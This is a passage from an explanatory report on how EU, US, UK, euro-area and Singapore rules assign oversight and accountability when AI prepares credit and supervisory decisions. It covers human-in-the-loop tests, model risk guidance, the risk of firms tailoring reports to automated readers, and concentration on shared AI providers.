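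Under Article 26, the system's user, in Anna's case the bank, must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. The bank must also monitor the system, keep its logs and tell applicants that it uses the system to make decisions about them or to help make them. Another article gives people a right to have the system's role explained when a decision based on high-risk output significantly affects them and, in their view, harms their fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, so Anna may be able to get an explanation even if an officer made up his own mind. This would fill part of the gap that Article 22 leaves.

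Neither article requires a person to approve each output or to spend a minimum time on it. An officer who handles 200 files a day could be competent, trained and formally free to disagree with the output, but lack the time to judge whether to do so. A bank that took "support" seriously would have to give the officer enough time for this, although the text doesn't mention time.

Some older models may be exempt for longer. The Act as adopted in 2024 exempts systems that are already in service when its duties begin, until their design changes significantly. It sets a separate deadline for public authorities. Banks freeze their credit models and retrain them occasionally, so how long a model stays exempt depends largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

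### "A principal basis" in US federal policy

The White House budget office sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI in Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum classifies AI as high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These interests include civil rights, privacy and access to credit, for companies as well as individuals. AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight".

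A principal basis need not be the only one, so this test is easier to meet than the "solely" test in Article 22. But a footnote recognizes that AI can be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the result. Suppose an agency guarantees loans to small businesses. A risk score that officials usually follow is high-impact, and a tool that translates tax documents is not. An LLM that drafts memos could be either. If the official opens the file and uses the memo as a guide to it, she has other grounds for her decision. If she reads only the memo, it is probably the basis for her decision.

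For high-impact uses, agencies must at a minimum test the system before using it, assess its impact, have someone who did not help develop it review that assessment, monitor the system, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. They must also give affected people access to a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. Agencies must test a commercial model even if they can't access its code.

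The memorandum exempts small, time-limited pilots if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The same official may waive a safeguard that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Agencies generally have to publish a summary of each waiver. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so an applicant can't sue an agency for skipping a test.

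Vought covers independent regulators, including the SEC, whose compliance plan had not yet settled how to govern high-impact uses. It is debatable whether the SEC's ranking of investment advisers is such a use. If staff work down the list, the ranking is surely a principal basis for choosing whom to examine. An examined firm has to open its records, which may affect its privacy. If the ranking misses a fraudulent adviser, he isn't harmed, and his clients' savings don't obviously fall under any of the listed interests. EU law doesn't cover missed cases either.

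### Reasons for refusing credit

US banks must explain credit refusals however much a machine contributed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It usually has 30 days from receiving a complete application. Telling her that she failed to "achieve a qualifying score" is not enough.

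Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must relate to factors that its scoring system actually scored or, if a person made the decision, to factors in the applicant's record that this person actually reviewed. An officer who read only an LLM's memo therefore can't cite factors that the memo left out, even sensible ones.

The law also covers business loans, but larger companies have to request the reasons in writing. If a bank cites weak cash flow, a wholesaler can reply that the memo must have missed a large new supply contract. The bank approves the loan with the forgotten guarantee on page 212, so it sends no notice of refusal that could expose that mistake.

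The principal reasons behind a machine-learning score can be hard to identify. Methods for dividing a score among its factors can disagree, so one may rank Anna's short credit history first and another her high debts. A notice also doesn't have to tell her what would have changed the result, which is the kind of information the CJEU suggested providing in the Dun & Bradstreet case. However, a US applicant gets her reasons without first having to show that the decision was automated.

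### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but rewrote this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" further, but ministers can specify in regulations which kinds of involvement qualify.

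This wording makes it difficult to argue that a signature alone is enough. An officer who approves 200 proposals in an hour spends 18 seconds on each, which is hardly enough time to read the files. The UK test also applies to the lender's decision, not to the score that the CJEU examined. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but are not bound by it.

At the same time, the UK relaxed its rules, so a lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make a fully automated decision unless it uses sensitive data, such as health data. The lender must inform the applicant, let her comment, provide human intervention if she asks and allow her to contest the result.

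### Do the tests reward a token human step?

Critics of tests like the one in Article 22 object that they reward firms for adding a person who doesn't affect the decision. A lender that openly automates refusals needs an exception and owes applicants an explanation. If it pays someone to click "confirm", it can claim that it needs no exception and owes no explanation. Reviewers often accept bad recommendations, as the experiments with bankers showed, so the applicant may lose her explanation without benefiting from the human review.

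The objection doesn't apply equally to all the rules:

| Rule | What triggers it | Can a human step avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR | A decision "based solely on automated processing", including a score on which the lender draws strongly | Yes, if the person's contribution is real or looks real |
| AI Act, credit scoring | A system that evaluates people's creditworthiness | No |
| M-25-21 | Output that is "a principal basis" for a decision | No, unless the person has substantial other grounds |
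| Regulation B | A refusal of credit | No |
| UK rules of 2025 | "No meaningful human involvement" | Yes, if it is meaningful |

Defenders of Article 22 can answer that authorities already look at how decisions are made in practice. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a firm can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The SCHUFA judgment also shows that judges are willing to look beyond a formal division of labour. This is a good answer in principle, but it depends on evidence that the bank holds and the applicant doesn't. She can't see how long the officer spent on her file, and by approving 30 extra loans, a bank can make its refusal rate look like the result of officers' judgement.

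Regulators could instead base duties on the system's purpose, as the AI Act does, or on the refusal, as Regulation B does. Firms would then gain nothing from a token signature, but they would have more reason to argue about what the software does. A developer might call a tool "document search" when in practice it ranks borrowers. An authority could still check the tool's function more easily than an officer's state of mind, because it can test the tool on sample files.

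The British approach also weakens the incentive to pretend that a person made a decision, because it lets lenders automate decisions. But more people will then get decisions that nobody looked at, and their protection will depend on whether they complain.

That may be less of a loss than it seems, because mandatory review of every file can make decisions worse. The loan officer in the earlier example corrects half of the AI's errors and overturns about 4.4% of its correct proposals. If she reviews 100 refusals, three of which are wrong, she will fix one or two and wrongly approve about four people. If she reviews only contested refusals, and we assume that 30 out of 100 are wrong, she will fix 15 and wrongly approve about three. That assumption is realistic only if wrongly refused applicants contest more often than others, and to do so they need to know the reason for the refusal well enough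 to recognise a mistake in it.

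## Who must answer for a decision that AI prepared?

If the wholesaler defaults on its €2 million loan and the bank loses €900,000, the bank's directors will want to know why nobody noticed the guarantee on page 212. The credit committee relied on a memo that an LLM had drafted and an analyst had corrected. A vendor had built the LLM, and an IT team had connected it to the file. Regulators in the US, the UK, the euro area and Singapore agree that the bank must answer for the decision, whoever built the software. They differ on which people in the bank must answer and what those people should have done beforehand.

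### How a bank keeps a model under control

For 15 years, US banks managed their models under the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It is built around "effective challenge", in which objective, informed people examine a model critically and can get it changed. According to the Federal Reserve's cover letter, this depends on incentives, competence and influence. For example, a validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on launching the model on time, and has no influence if managers can ignore their reports.

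The process for the model that scores Anna starts with an inventory, in which the bank records what the model is for, which data it uses, any limits on its use, who is responsible for it and when it was last validated. One person or unit keeps the inventory for the whole bank, which makes it easier to notice when several models depend on the same faulty data.

People who neither built the model nor use it then validate it. They check its design and data, change the inputs slightly to see whether the score jumps, and compare its predictions with the outcomes of loans that the developers did not use to build it. If they find serious weaknesses, the bank should reject the model or approve it only within tight limits, for example for car loans but not for mortgages.

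After approval, the bank monitors the model. Among 1,000 loans with a predicted default risk of 3%, between 20 and 40 should default about 95% of the time if defaults are independent, so 60 defaults would be a reason to investigate. Borrowers tend to default together in a recession, so a sensible bank would allow for a wider range but still look into the cause.

Under SR 11-7, banks were also supposed to monitor overrides, recording why staff departed from the model and tracking how those decisions turned out. If overrides consistently improved the results, the model probably needed rebuilding.

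Before a bank replaces a model, it should test the old and new versions against the same outcomes. Under SR 11-7, recently retired models stayed in the inventory, which is useful if a customer disputes a refusal based on a version the bank no longer runs.

A bank that buys a model should follow the same steps, even if it cannot see the code. It should get the vendor's test results and a description of the model's limits, test the model on data about its own borrowers, and plan for what to do if the vendor withdraws it.

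### What the 2026 revision left out

On 17 April 2026, the US banking agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main steps but is less demanding:

| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex ones, and no fixed rules or simple spreadsheet sums |
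| Generative AI and AI agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how it changes |
| Overrides | Analyse the reasons and results | No longer part of the advice on monitoring |
| Inventory | Models in use, in development or recently retired | Models in use or in development |
| A bank that doesn't follow the guidance | Should bring its practices into line | Faces no supervisory criticism for this alone |

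The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew separate guidance on credit-scoring models and on models that detect money laundering. The agencies left generative AI and agents out of the new guidance because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving", and they expect each bank to work out suitable controls itself. The new guidance therefore covers the model that scores Anna but not the LLM that drafted the wholesaler's memo.

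SR 11-7 didn't clearly cover such an LLM either, because it defined a model by its quantitative output, and a memo is text. In a footnote, it said only that banks should also control more qualitative methods rigorously. Its most useful test, comparing predictions with outcomes, doesn't work on a memo that makes no numerical prediction.

Banks are still responsible for systems the guidance excludes, and supervisors can act against unsafe practices that result from poorly managed models. An opinion piece in American Banker predicts that examiners will keep asking how banks test and challenge generative AI. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule despite being called guidance. In June 2026, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported,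 citing unnamed sources, that examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening.

The OCC partly filled the gap in November with a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. In its example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. This is sensible but incomplete, because the wholesaler's memo was also an internal draft. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law firm's commentary, quotes a more helpful passage, which says that a tool approved for internal research may need another review before it becomes "decision-relevant".

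The OCC also suggests that banks describe a system's purpose in terms they can test. "Supports credit analysis" is too vague, but a bank can test "finds every guarantee in the file" by planting guarantees in old files and counting how many the LLM finds. But the framework mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do and creates no new requirements, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026). A bank therefore doesn't break a rule by skipping such a test.

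### When a manager answers in person

The UK holds named individuals responsible as well as firms. Under its senior managers regime, each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that sets out their area. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, regulators can act against a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in that area or to keep the business under effective control. The regulator has to prove this failure, so a manager isn't automatically liable when something goes wrong.

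A senior manager can be held personally responsible for technology that a firm buys from a supplier, as a case from before the current wave of AI shows. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many couldn't get into their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. He had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB obtained enough assurance about its supplier's readiness. The regulator expected him to question the supplier's account of the software.

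If the wholesaler's bank were British, regulators probably could not act against the manager in charge of business lending over one bad loan alone. They would have a stronger case if testers had told her in March that the LLM missed one guarantee in ten and she had done nothing by September. She would be in a much better position if she had restricted the tool or told analysts to search for guarantees themselves until the vendor fixed it.

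According to Regulation Tomorrow, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA in January 2026 to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) followed in October and gives examples of good and poor practice. The guidance covers tools that staff use to support their decisions, including tools from outside suppliers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

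The FCA found that some firms had introduced AI before deciding who would govern it, and that their staff had no clear way to escalate risks, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). The FCA wants senior managers to seek the information and expertise they need, and doesn't want human oversight to become a box-ticking exercise. A firm should be able to explain who oversees its AI day to day and who is ultimately accountable, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

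The lawyer David Rundle complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. He has a point, because telling managers to take reasonable steps largely repeats their existing duty. A manager still doesn't know whether testing an LLM on 50 old files would be enough. But a fixed number would suit few firms, and some would stop testing once they reached it.

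Others object that managers should not have to answer for AI they don't fully understand. According to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), the FCA replies that it is reasonable to expect a senior manager to understand it. How fair this is depends on what the manager has to understand. Few managers could explain how an LLM produces a sentence, but any of them could ask how often the model leaves out a guarantee and refuse to use it if nobody knows.

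The Mills Review, which the FCA published in July 2026, looks at how much more of this work firms may hand over to AI by 2030. It describes five levels of autonomy, listed in Mondaq's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). At the fourth level, AI prepares decisions and a person signs off on key steps. At the fifth, AI carries out approved actions and a person only monitors it. The review therefore considers a system highly autonomous even if a manager describes it as "only preparing" decisions.

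### Bought-in AI in the euro area and Singapore

The ECB holds a bank's management body, its top decision-making and supervisory board, ultimately responsible. In his February 2026 speech, Machado said that AI "does not dilute responsibility" and if anything raises the standard expected of banks. Generative AI makes this responsibility harder to meet because banks often depend on a few outside providers whose models they can't fully inspect. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act nevertheless leaves a bank fully responsible for meeting its obligations when it buys technology services. In *FinTech and Traditional Banks*, slides presenting his personal views on supervision, Cometa (2026) likewise argues that a bank cannot outsource responsibility to a vendor or an algorithm.

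More practically, Machado worries that banks split responsibility among IT, data scientists, business lines and control staff. GFTN's *The Governance of Agentic AI and Frontier Models in Financial Services* (2026) reports Ian Phoenix of the FCA as saying that if three agents in a chain are each right 80% of the time, the whole chain is right only about half the time. If a different person is responsible for each agent, all three can report 80% accuracy while nobody reports the accuracy of the whole chain.

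The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. Under the draft, a financial institution's board and senior management would oversee its AI risks. The institution would keep an inventory of its AI and judge each use by its possible impact, complexity and how much the institution relies on it. It would then apply controls such as testing, human oversight and monitoring throughout the system's life. Unlike the American revision, the draft covers generative AI and agents. At the event GFTN describes, Kenneth Gay of MAS said that Singapore takes the same position on accountability as the FCA.

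Judging AI by how much an institution relies on it would put the wholesaler's memo in a higher category than the label "internal drafting" suggests. But the bank rates its own reliance, and could rate it as low because a committee approves every loan. To check that rating, MAS would have to look at how often committee members open the original file.

### What can a bank or a candidate demand from the ECB?

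Supervisors also have to answer for work that AI prepared. The OCC disclosed in a footnote to its November framework that it had used AI to prepare the text and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved it. The disclosure was useful, although it doesn't identify the human. In the euro area, the people and banks affected by a supervisory decision have rights written for decisions that staff prepared.

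Suppose the ECB plans to reject Jorge because an AI translation turned "by mutual agreement" into "after his dismissal". The ECB must normally let him comment before it makes a decision that harms him, and it may rely only on objections he could comment on. He would see the dismissal in the draft and correct it, without needing to know that software had made the mistake. He could also point out a fact in his favour that a summary had left out, because he knows his own history.

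This right is weaker when the software supplies information about other banks. Say the ECB orders a bank to replace a payment supplier within six months, because a search of earlier cases found 12 banks that were given the same deadline. The search missed five banks that were given two years. The bank can argue that six months is too short, but it doesn't know about those five and can't see their confidential files.

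Access to the ECB's file helps only partly. Under the ECB's 2014 procedural rules, the file includes all documents that the ECB obtained, produced or assembled during the procedure, in any format. An AI summary saved with the case therefore seems to belong to the file. However, the right of access doesn't cover confidential information, which can include internal documents, so the ECB could probably withhold the summary. A ranking that appeared on a screen but that nobody saved might not be in the file.

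The ECB must also give the main facts and legal reasons for its decision. This duty doesn't require it to disclose that an LLM found those facts or drafted the reasons. Data protection law may give people further rights if their data are involved, but a company can't rely on those rights in the same way.

A bank or candidate can ask the ECB's Administrative Board of Review to examine a decision. The Board has five members from outside the ECB's staff, and its opinion isn't binding. The bank or candidate can also challenge the decision in the EU's General Court. EU judges can check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the conclusion, and whether the authority carefully considered all the relevant facts. So Jorge could win by showing that the translation was wrong or that the ECB ignored something important, without having to prove why the software failed.

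Judges are more reluctant to replace the ECB's assessment with their own. In 2023, the CJEU overturned a judgment in favour of the French bank Crédit Lyonnais because the General Court had done so. If an LLM summary contains every relevant fact but puts the worrying ones first, the ECB's assessment may lean towards caution without containing any error that a court would correct.

No court seems to have ruled yet on whether an AI summary or ranking made an ECB or SEC decision unlawful. This may partly be because the people affected rarely find out that such a summary or ranking was used.

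### What can a firm demand from a US agency?

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, US courts can set aside an agency's final action if it is arbitrary. In *State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and rationally connect the facts to its choice. If an adviser submits bank records that clear him and the SEC ignores them in its final order because a summary left them out, he has a good argument that the order is arbitrary.

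The court usually works from the record the agency compiled. Agencies generally leave internal advice and drafts out of that record, and courts seldom question officials about how they reached a decision. Like a staff memo, an AI summary written for a commissioner would probably be left out. But if the SEC relied on a risk score as evidence of wrongdoing, it would have to put the score in the record, and the adviser could challenge it.

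Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Jarkesy*, the SEC has had to prove its case to a jury, if the defendant wants one, when it seeks penalties for fraud. If it seeks them from an adviser who ranks near the top of its list of risky firms, the adviser can question witnesses and present evidence at trial.

### Does the law reach an adviser chosen by a risk score?

Scholars disagree about whether these protections are enough. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in 2017 that agencies' use of machine learning can fit comfortably within existing US law. David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho, who studied the SEC's tools, argued in 2020 that conventional review has serious shortcomings for such systems, partly because courts seldom review how an agency chooses its targets.

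Take Marta, who runs a small, honest advisory firm. A model gives her firm a high risk score, and SEC staff decide to examine it:

| Stage | What the score does | What Marta can contest |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Puts her firm on the list | Practically nothing |
| Examination | May guide where staff look first | A subpoena, if the SEC asks a court to enforce it |
| Letter with findings | Has no direct role | The findings, in a reply to staff |
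| Charge and trial | Can't replace evidence of a violation | The facts and the legal claims against her |

Existing law protects Marta well at the end of this process. Nobody can punish her for a score alone, and if the examiners find nothing, the matter usually ends there. US law allows reasonable examination of registered advisers' records at any time, so she never had a right to be left alone, and the SEC could have picked her at random. Requiring the SEC to defend every selection in court would take staff time away from examinations and could teach dishonest advisers how to avoid a high score.

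That answer is strong for a single examination but weaker for a pattern of examinations that may each be lawful. The regulator in the earlier example oversees 1,000 small and 1,000 large advisers who break the rules equally often. If a distorted model sends all 400 yearly examinations to small firms, and staff choose among those firms at random, Marta has a 40% chance of being examined each year. Over five years, she can expect two examinations and has about a 92% chance of at least one. At 60 hours each, she would spend 120 hours on the two examinations, while her large competitors would spend none.

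To challenge the pattern as discrimination, Marta would need evidence about how the SEC treated similar firms, and the SEC holds most of it. Firm size also isn't a protected characteristic like race, so the SEC would only need a rational reason for treating small firms differently. It could cite the violations it had found at small firms, although it had found none at larger firms because it hadn't looked there.

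The clients of a fraudulent large adviser are even worse off. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. If a low score keeps examiners away from the fraudster, his clients will have practically no way to challenge it. Coglianese and Lehr therefore have the better argument about penalties, and Engstrom and Ho about selection.

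In some other settings, courts review how inspection targets are selected. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant when the owner objects, and accepted that they could get one by showing that the business was chosen under a general plan based on neutral criteria. The SEC doesn't need a warrant to examine a registered adviser. In the euro area, the ECB inspects a bank on site under a decision that states the inspection's subject and purpose, and the bank can challenge that decision in court. But the ECB can state a purpose without revealing how it ranked that bank against the others.

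European judges have gone further where software selects people. In a 2022 case about screening airline passengers, the CJEU held that a person must be able to understand the screening well enough to decide whether to go to court. In 2020, a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that flagged people for possible benefit and tax fraud, because the system was not transparent and verifiable enough. Both cases relied on rights to privacy or data protection, which would protect Marta more than her firm.

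Civil society groups were the main plaintiffs in the SyRI case, and they could sue without waiting for someone to learn that the system had flagged them. In a US federal court, such groups would first have to show a concrete injury. That would be difficult for clients of an adviser whom the SEC never examined, since they may not discover the fraud until their money is gone.

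## What happens when firms and supervisors both rely on AI?

Banks are responsible for what they tell their supervisors, and supervisors are responsible for the conclusions they draw from it. Both now use AI for preparatory work. In his October 2025 speech, Machado warned of "AI talking to AI", in which banks use AI to draft what they send to the ECB, supervisors use AI to review it, and real risks stay hidden. He said this could happen if supervisors are careless, but gave no example of it happening.

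Suppose a bank's policy is to lend no more than 80% of a property's value, but 400 of last year's 1,000 mortgages exceeded the limit. The bank's LLM writes that managers approved all exceptions in line with the policy, and the supervisor's LLM condenses this to "exceptions policy in place and followed". Both statements are true, but neither the bank's risk officer, who checked the draft, nor the supervisor, who read the summary, has seen the number 400. People write sentences like these too, but a clumsy 30-page report from the mortgage department might have included a table with the number in it.

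### Machado's three checks

Machado's first countermeasure is to sample raw data. A supervisor who opens 60 of the 1,000 mortgage files at random will find about 24 exceptions and realise that the policy hardly limits anything. As with closed payment alerts, sampling works less well for rare problems. If only five of the files contain a forged valuation, the sample has about a 27% chance of including one, and the supervisor would still have to recognise the forgery.

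The second is to compare what banks write with independent indicators. If a bank writes that its borrowers are coping well, the supervisor can look at local house prices, late payments at other banks in the region and the price of the bank's bonds. A figure from the bank's internal dashboard is a much weaker check because the LLM may have drawn its text from the same dashboard, in which case the two will agree even if the dashboard is wrong.

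Questioning anything that looks too neat becomes harder as more banks use LLMs. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), a preprint about companies that exaggerate their use of AI, argues that a sophisticated account of a firm's technology now costs about the same to produce whether or not the technology exists. Investors therefore lose one way to tell real competence from invented.

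The same reasoning applies to a bank's account of its controls. Suppose one bank in five is badly run, and that without LLMs 90% of the well-run banks and 30% of the badly run ones submit a tidy report. Only about 8% of the tidy reports then come from badly run banks, so a tidy report is mildly reassuring. If LLMs raise the two shares to 95% and 90%, the figure rises to 19%, and a tidy report is almost no evidence that a bank is well run. A supervisor who questioned every tidy report would also have to question 94% of all reports. Neat facts are a more useful warning than tidy prose. If a bank reports no IT failures for 12 months in a row, for example, the supervisor should call the bank, however well or badly the report is written.

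### Companies already write for machines

Some of the best evidence that firms adapt to machine readers comes from the annual and quarterly reports that US listed companies file with the SEC. Automated downloads of these reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) used a company's expected machine downloads to measure its machine readership. Companies with more machine readers wrote filings that were easier for software to process and avoided words that algorithms count as negative.

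That pattern alone doesn't prove that companies were writing for machines, because those with many machine readers may simply have had better news. The researchers therefore looked at what changed after 2011, when Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context. The list gave companies a good idea of which words software would count. If companies with many machine readers then reduced their use of the listed words more than other companies did, machine reading is a likely reason.

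In an invented example, listed words make up 2% of the text in both groups before 2011. Afterwards, the share falls to 1.6% at companies with many machine readers and to 1.9% at the others. The second group's decline of 0.1 percentage points reflects whatever affected everyone, such as the recovery from the financial crisis. Subtracting it from the first group's decline of 0.4 points gives an estimated effect of machine readers of 0.3 points. A further check is to look at words that only older dictionaries for human readers treat as negative, since better news should make those rarer too.

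Cao and colleagues found that companies avoided words that algorithms count as negative more than words that only human dictionaries count as negative. Better news doesn't easily explain that difference. The journal version, *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), adds a second event, the 2018 release of BERT, a language model that reads words in context. It also attributes the decline in measured negative tone to machine readership. Managers seem to have adapted their voices as well. At companies with many machine readers, audio software rated managers' speech as more positive and excited.

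This is fairly strong evidence that companies adapt, because the change followed what the software could measure. It is weaker evidence about bank supervision. The filings were public, and the machine readers in the study largely served investors, who can buy or sell within seconds. A bank that misleads its supervisor also risks a penalty. Avoiding a word isn't necessarily deception, since "results were lower" can be as honest as "losses". In a summary of the research, Cao and colleagues describe manipulation only as a possible outcome of this feedback.

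### When a bank can guess the score

The SEC's model for ranking investment advisers also measured tone by counting negative financial terms, as the agency's chief economist said in a public speech in 2017. An adviser who wanted a lower risk score could have guessed from the speech what to change.

An LLM makes such guessing much easier. Suppose a supervisor's software scores each bank's report on its IT risks out of 100, and the scores of different drafts about the same bank have a standard deviation of five points. The bank builds an imitation of the software, has an LLM write 200 drafts and submits the one that the imitation scores highest. If the imitation is good, the supervisor's software will on average give that draft nearly 14 points more than a typical one, even though the bank has done nothing to reduce its IT risks.

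The bank could do this without the formula. A large bank has years of old submissions and knows which passages prompted questions from supervisors, so it could train a model to predict which sentences will attract attention. A manager who asks the LLM for "a version that gets fewer questions than last year" will get much the same result, even if nobody at the bank intends to deceive anyone.

There are still good reasons to publish what a score is based on. An honest bank can fix only the problems it knows about, and secret criteria are hard to challenge. The danger of gaming depends mostly on whether a bank can improve its score more easily by rewriting a report than by repairing the problem. A score based on how many loans default is much harder to game than one based on how a bank describes its lending, even if the bank knows both formulas exactly.

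### Two checks with the same blind spot

A supervisor's review is most useful when it catches what the bank's own review missed. If the bank's AI and the supervisor's AI each miss 10% of the serious errors in a report, and their misses are independent, only 1% of the errors (10% × 10%) pass both. If the two systems miss exactly the same errors, 10% pass both, and the supervisor's check catches nothing the bank's check missed.

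Most real cases probably lie in between. In general,

share that passes both = share the bank misses × share of those that the supervisor also misses

If a bank's AI and its supervisor's AI each catch 90% of errors and their misses are independent, 1% of errors pass both checks. If the supervisor's AI instead misses 60% of the errors that the bank's AI missed, 6% pass both. Testing each system separately would not reveal this difference, because each would still catch 90%.

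A bank and its supervisor are more likely to miss the same problems if they use the same underlying model, but they won't necessarily miss all the same ones. They give the model different instructions and documents, and the supervisor's version may detect a problem because its input includes reports from 20 other banks. Different models can also miss the same problems, because developers train them on much of the same text.

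If the bank's AI leaves a fact out of the submission and the supervisor works only from that submission, the supervisor will miss the fact too. In the mortgage example, the supervisor could use a better model from another company and still not find the 400 exceptions, because the number isn't in the text. The supervisor needs the underlying records to find such omissions, since a different model only helps against misreadings.

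The ECB's published results for its AI tools mostly concern time saved, so they don't show how often the tools miss the same errors as the banks' systems. The ECB and a bank could measure this by planting 100 errors in old submissions and running both systems on them. If each system missed ten, about one error would be missed by both by chance. If both missed the same eight, the ECB's AI would largely be repeating the bank's check.

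### When many firms react alike

Banks can share blind spots with each other as well as with their supervisor. In a speech in Venice in June 2026, Lagarde warned that when banks rely on the same language models, the diversity that used to protect the system starts to disappear, and banks see risks and move in the same direction at the same time, according to Știrile ProTV's *Nouă din zece bănci europene folosesc deja IA*. The Brussels Times reports that scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, have warned of the same effect in markets, where similar reactions could reinforce price moves.

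Suppose 20 banks lend to hotels, and each has a 10% chance in any month of deciding that hotels are too risky. On average, two banks stop lending each month. If they decide independently, the chance that ten or more stop in the same month is below one in 100,000, so a sound hotel can nearly always find another lender. If all 20 follow the same AI model, the average is still two, but every bank stops lending in one month out of ten, and sound hotels may fail for lack of credit. A supervisor who reviews one bank at a time could miss this risk, because each bank's decision would look sensible and have a well-written explanation.

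Real banks never decide independently, because they read the same news and follow the same capital rules. But they have different customers, data and limits, so even identical models would not give them the same answers. Judging by the ECB's workshops and Lagarde's figure for asset managers, few financial firms so far let language models make such decisions. Common reactions are therefore more a reason to watch what firms adopt next than an explanation for past problems.

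A November 2026 ECB study found that AI could expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, one bank might use a provider's model to draft credit memos, while another uses the same provider's model to investigate payment alerts and an asset manager uses it to summarise research. A faulty update or an outage at the provider would affect all three on the same day.

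Before most of these uses existed, Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) wrote in the ECB's *The rise of artificial intelligence* that wide use of AI from a few suppliers could increase operational risk and herding. According to the foreword to the ECB's November 2026 *Financial Stability Review* (2026), "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" amplifies operational risk for both firms and public authorities.

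### The June 2026 cut-off

In June 2026 European users lost access to two advanced American models when their provider suspended it in response to a US export-control directive covering the models. A few weeks later the provider restored the general-purpose model, but the other, which had weaker safeguards against cyber misuse, remained available only to organisations that the US government had vetted. *EZB/Lagarde* (Bentzien, 2026) reports that Lagarde described the episode in her speech of 1 October and said it had passed without visible disruption to the financial system.

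That suggests that European finance did not depend critically on those two models in the summer of 2026. Losing a model could do more damage in the future if firms have by then cut the staff who could do its work. For example, the bank whose agent prepares 1,000 payment alerts a month needs 200 analyst hours instead of 500. If it has kept its analysts, losing the agent would be a nuisance. If it has cut their hours to 200, they could review only 400 alerts a month by hand, and the backlog would grow by 600 a month until the agent returned. If the bank's supervisor uses the same provider, the supervisor would lose its own reading tools just when it needs to find out which banks are in trouble.

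Lagarde worries about deliberate disruption as well as accidents. In Vienna in September, she said that another country could threaten to cut off AI or change the terms of access to gain leverage in negotiations over tariffs or digital taxes, according to UNN's *Europe faces an unprecedented risk of being cut off from AI technologies* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Lagarde* that the US hosts 75% of the world's AI computing power and Europe 5%.

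CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports that, according to the ECB, relying on large foreign providers can also make banks more resilient to cyberattacks, because these providers often have privileged access to the most capable models and know how to use them. But it also reports that about a fifth of banks' cyber incidents began at outside providers.

Lagarde wants Europe to develop models that are "good enough" for most tasks and run on European infrastructure. This would make a cut-off from abroad less dangerous, but if every European bank and supervisor moved to the same model, the banks and the authorities checking them would all be prone to the same errors. Protecting access is a separate goal from keeping checks independent, which requires several models, wherever they come from.

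### What if supervisors can read everything?

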